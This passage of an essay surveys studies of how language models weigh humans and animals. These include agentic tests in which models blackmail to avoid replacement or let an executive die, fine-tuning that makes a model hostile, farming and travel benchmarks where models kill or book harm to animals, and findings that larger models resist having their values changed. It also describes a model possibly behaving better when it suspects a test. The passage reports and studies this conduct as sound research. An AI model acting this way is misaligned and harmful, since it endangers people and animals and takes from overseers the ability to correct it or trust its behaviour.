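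The comparison with human judges suggests that the machine-written descriptions weren't simply better, though there were few judges. Preferring a style of writing is also different from valuing AI systems' welfare. But an employer who used an LLM to sort job applications might still turn away people who wrote their own letters, even if the model had no bias for or against the people themselves.

Tests of direct conflict between models and people have produced more alarming results. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (June 2025) tested 16 models from several companies as email agents at fictional firms. In some scenarios, the model learned that the firm was about to replace it or that the firm's new plans conflicted with its assigned goal. Many models resorted to blackmail. In a more extreme scenario, most cancelled an emergency alert and left an executive to die.

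The researchers deliberately removed most of the harmless options, so the results can't be used to estimate how often this would happen in ordinary use. But these models sacrificed someone even though they knew what people are and usually spoke kindly about them.

Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in about 55% of runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, and about 7% of those in which it wrote that it was being tested. By the earlier inequality *g* > *p* × *h*, a model that gives weight to its victims should become more careful as the probability that they are real rises, but the opposite happened here. Perhaps the model behaved well when it suspected a test because it was trying to pass. Runs already heading towards blackmail may also have contained less reflection about whether the situation was a test.

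Training can also make a model hostile to people. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o further on 6,000 examples in which an assistant supplied code with security flaws and didn't mention them. The examples contained nothing about the place of humans in the world, but when asked a selected set of unrelated questions, the retrained model gave harmful or hostile answers about a fifth of the time, sometimes saying that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers to those questions.

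When the users in the training examples instead asked for the flawed code for a computer security class, the model did not become hostile, so the code alone wasn't responsible. The hostile model seems to have learned what kind of assistant would secretly give someone dangerous code, and to have answered other questions in that character.

Indifference doesn't explain this hostility, because an indifferent model would have no reason to bring up enslaving people when asked for its thoughts about humans and AI. The experiment mostly measured what the model said, and most of its answers were still normal. But the experiment shows how easily developers could change a model's attitude to people while training it to do something else.

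### Animals in the way

The claim that an AI would ignore living things covers animals as well as people. *HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026) nearly recreated the builder's choice about the anthill. Nine LLMs drove tractors in a text-based farming game, aiming to harvest as much corn as possible. When an animal blocked the way, the model could drive over it using no extra fuel or go around it, which usually took two units. The tractors had enough fuel to finish the harvest without killing any animals.

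In one version of the game, the instructions added that the crew's score would depend partly on "morality", without defining it. Five of the six reasoning models killed fewer than 6% of the animals they met. Across all nine models, the rate ran from 0.4% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 98.8% for GPT-4o mini. When the researchers removed the references to morality, all six reasoning models drove over more than 84% of the animals.

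The models understood the game. Hitting a rock damaged the tractor and used ten units of fuel, and they hit fewer than 1% of the rocks. They also had little to gain by killing animals, since GPT-5.6 Terra killed only three and was still the best harvester. When morality wasn't mentioned, the models usually valued an animal at less than two units of spare fuel.

The hay bales on the field help to separate concern for animals from general caution, because driving over a bale used no fuel either. GPT-5.6 Sol avoided almost all the animals, but it avoided the bales too, and its stated reason was to avoid damaging them. Most of the other models spared animals more often than bales when the instructions mentioned morality. All nine models killed wild animals more often than farm animals, which suggests that some of their restraint came from protecting the farmer's property.

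A person playing a farming game might also run over an imaginary pig. The models were instructed to act as though the game were real, but nobody can be sure that they did. A model might also have swerved to raise its morality score, an instrumental reason to spare the animal that would disappear if the scoring changed.

Even with the score in place, some models killed more animals when the researchers added four short points about how the tractor worked. Claude Sonnet 5 went from killing 3% of the animals it met to killing 18%, and for Gemini 2.5 Flash the share rose from 4% to 39%. Irrelevant text of the same length had no such effect. The extra points may have made the models treat the decision as a technical one.

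An earlier test didn't mention the harm. In *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight*, Brazilek, Christoph and colleagues (2026) had ten LLMs book outings for enthusiastic tourists. A customer in Seville might ask for an authentic local spectacle, and the model could book a bullfight, a flamenco show or a cathedral tour. An agent that picked at random would have avoided harming animals 65% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 avoided it 64.7% of the time, and the other nine did much worse, with GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 at 19%.

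The researchers had made the harmful outing the closest match to the request, so random choice isn't a fair standard for a model trying to please the customer. The models rarely gave up a slightly better match for the animals' sake. Every model improved, by 17 to 77 percentage points, when the instructions described the travel company as one that cared about people, animals and places. The models could evidently recognise the problem but seldom acted on it without such a prompt.

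The models also did better on activities the public already objects to, avoiding swimming with captive dolphins in Hawaii 83% of the time but camel rides in Morocco only 2%. Across the 13 scenarios, they were more likely to avoid an activity if people had written and searched more about its effects on animals. This fits the idea that LLMs learn concern for animals from human writing and have the same gaps in that concern.

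How developers train a model to talk about itself may also affect what it says about animals. *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs* (2026) describes adjusting models' internal signals to make the models say they were conscious. This made their answers to a social survey more like people's and changed what they said about the mental capacities of animals. A company that trained its model to deny having a mind might therefore unintentionally change what the model says about other minds.

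### What a stated choice says about action

The animal tests show why nobody should infer a model's conduct from its answers to a questionnaire. Brazilek and colleagues cite earlier work in which models justified harm to farmed animals but refused to justify it for other animals. In the tractor tests, the models spared farmed animals more often than wild ones. The two studies grouped animals slightly differently, but the reversal is hard to explain if one fixed ranking governs both what a model says and what it does.

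Models can also rank differently on two tests of how they act. Of the four models that took both the farming and the travel tests, Gemini 2.5 Flash came first in the travel test and last at sparing animals in the farming test. The travel test measures whether a model notices a harm that nobody has pointed out, while in the farming test the model sees the animal and the price and decides whether to pay.

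Models' stated preferences have some connection to their later choices. Mazeika and colleagues asked models open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire, and compared the answers with the fitted utilities. The largest models named their highest-ranked option more than 60% of the time, well above chance for a choice among many paintings, though they still only had to name a painting.

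Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, tested models' preferences through their choices instead of asking what they liked. They had a model write about two imaginary places with meaningless names, and added a pattern of signals to its network while it wrote about one of them. They derived the pattern by comparing the network's activity on passages about pleasant and unpleasant states of mind. After removing the pattern, they asked the model to choose between the places. Five of the seven models clearly leaned towards places linked with the pleasant pattern and away from those linked with the unpleasant one, even when the visible text was identical.

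Berg and Kaiser's findings bear on incapacity, the view that nothing can matter to an AI. A state inside the models they studied affected the models' later choices much as pleasant and unpleasant experiences affect an animal's, though Berg and Kaiser leave open whether the models felt anything. The state also affected the models' predictions about where somebody else would choose to go, so the models seem to have treated the pleasantness as a fact about the place. In the one model family whose training stages were compared, the effect appeared mainly when developers trained the model on preferred answers. This supports the earlier point that training can produce goals without evolution or a body.

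### What the tests say about more capable systems

Trends across model sizes are an uncertain guide to how future systems will value humans, because studies disagree on whether preferences become more coherent as models get larger. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models had more coherent preferences, which were also more alike. Encouragingly, larger models were more opposed to gaining power by force, but they were also less willing to have their own values changed. Ajayi and colleagues found no steady gain in coherence with size. With reasoning switched on, GPT-5.4-Mini passed their coherence test on 74.3% of the curves, compared with 58.6% for the larger GPT-5.4.

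The fitted curves are also a poor guide to decisions on a much larger scale. With *a* at 2, saving eight billion people instead of four billion adds about 1.4 to the utility, the same as saving two people instead of one. A powerful AI that followed such a curve would treat the deaths of half of humanity as a modest loss. But the formula fits answers about the quantities the researchers tested, and nobody has shown that a model would follow it beyond them.

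Developers can deliberately change these weights. Mazeika and colleagues trained a small Llama model to match the votes of a simulated citizens' assembly, and its agreement with the majority on new questions rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. The citizens were themselves LLMs playing people from census records, so the result shows only that the method works, not that it produces the values real citizens would want. How much weight a future model gives human lives will depend on its own training and can't be determined from today's figures.

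A more capable system will also choose from a different set of options. Most of these tests list the options and mention the person or animal that would suffer. An AI planning a power grid would come up with its own options, possibly searching through millions, and might never be told that one of them would leave a town without water or how much it would take to avoid that. The travel test is closer to this situation because the customer never mentions animals, so the model has to think of them without help.
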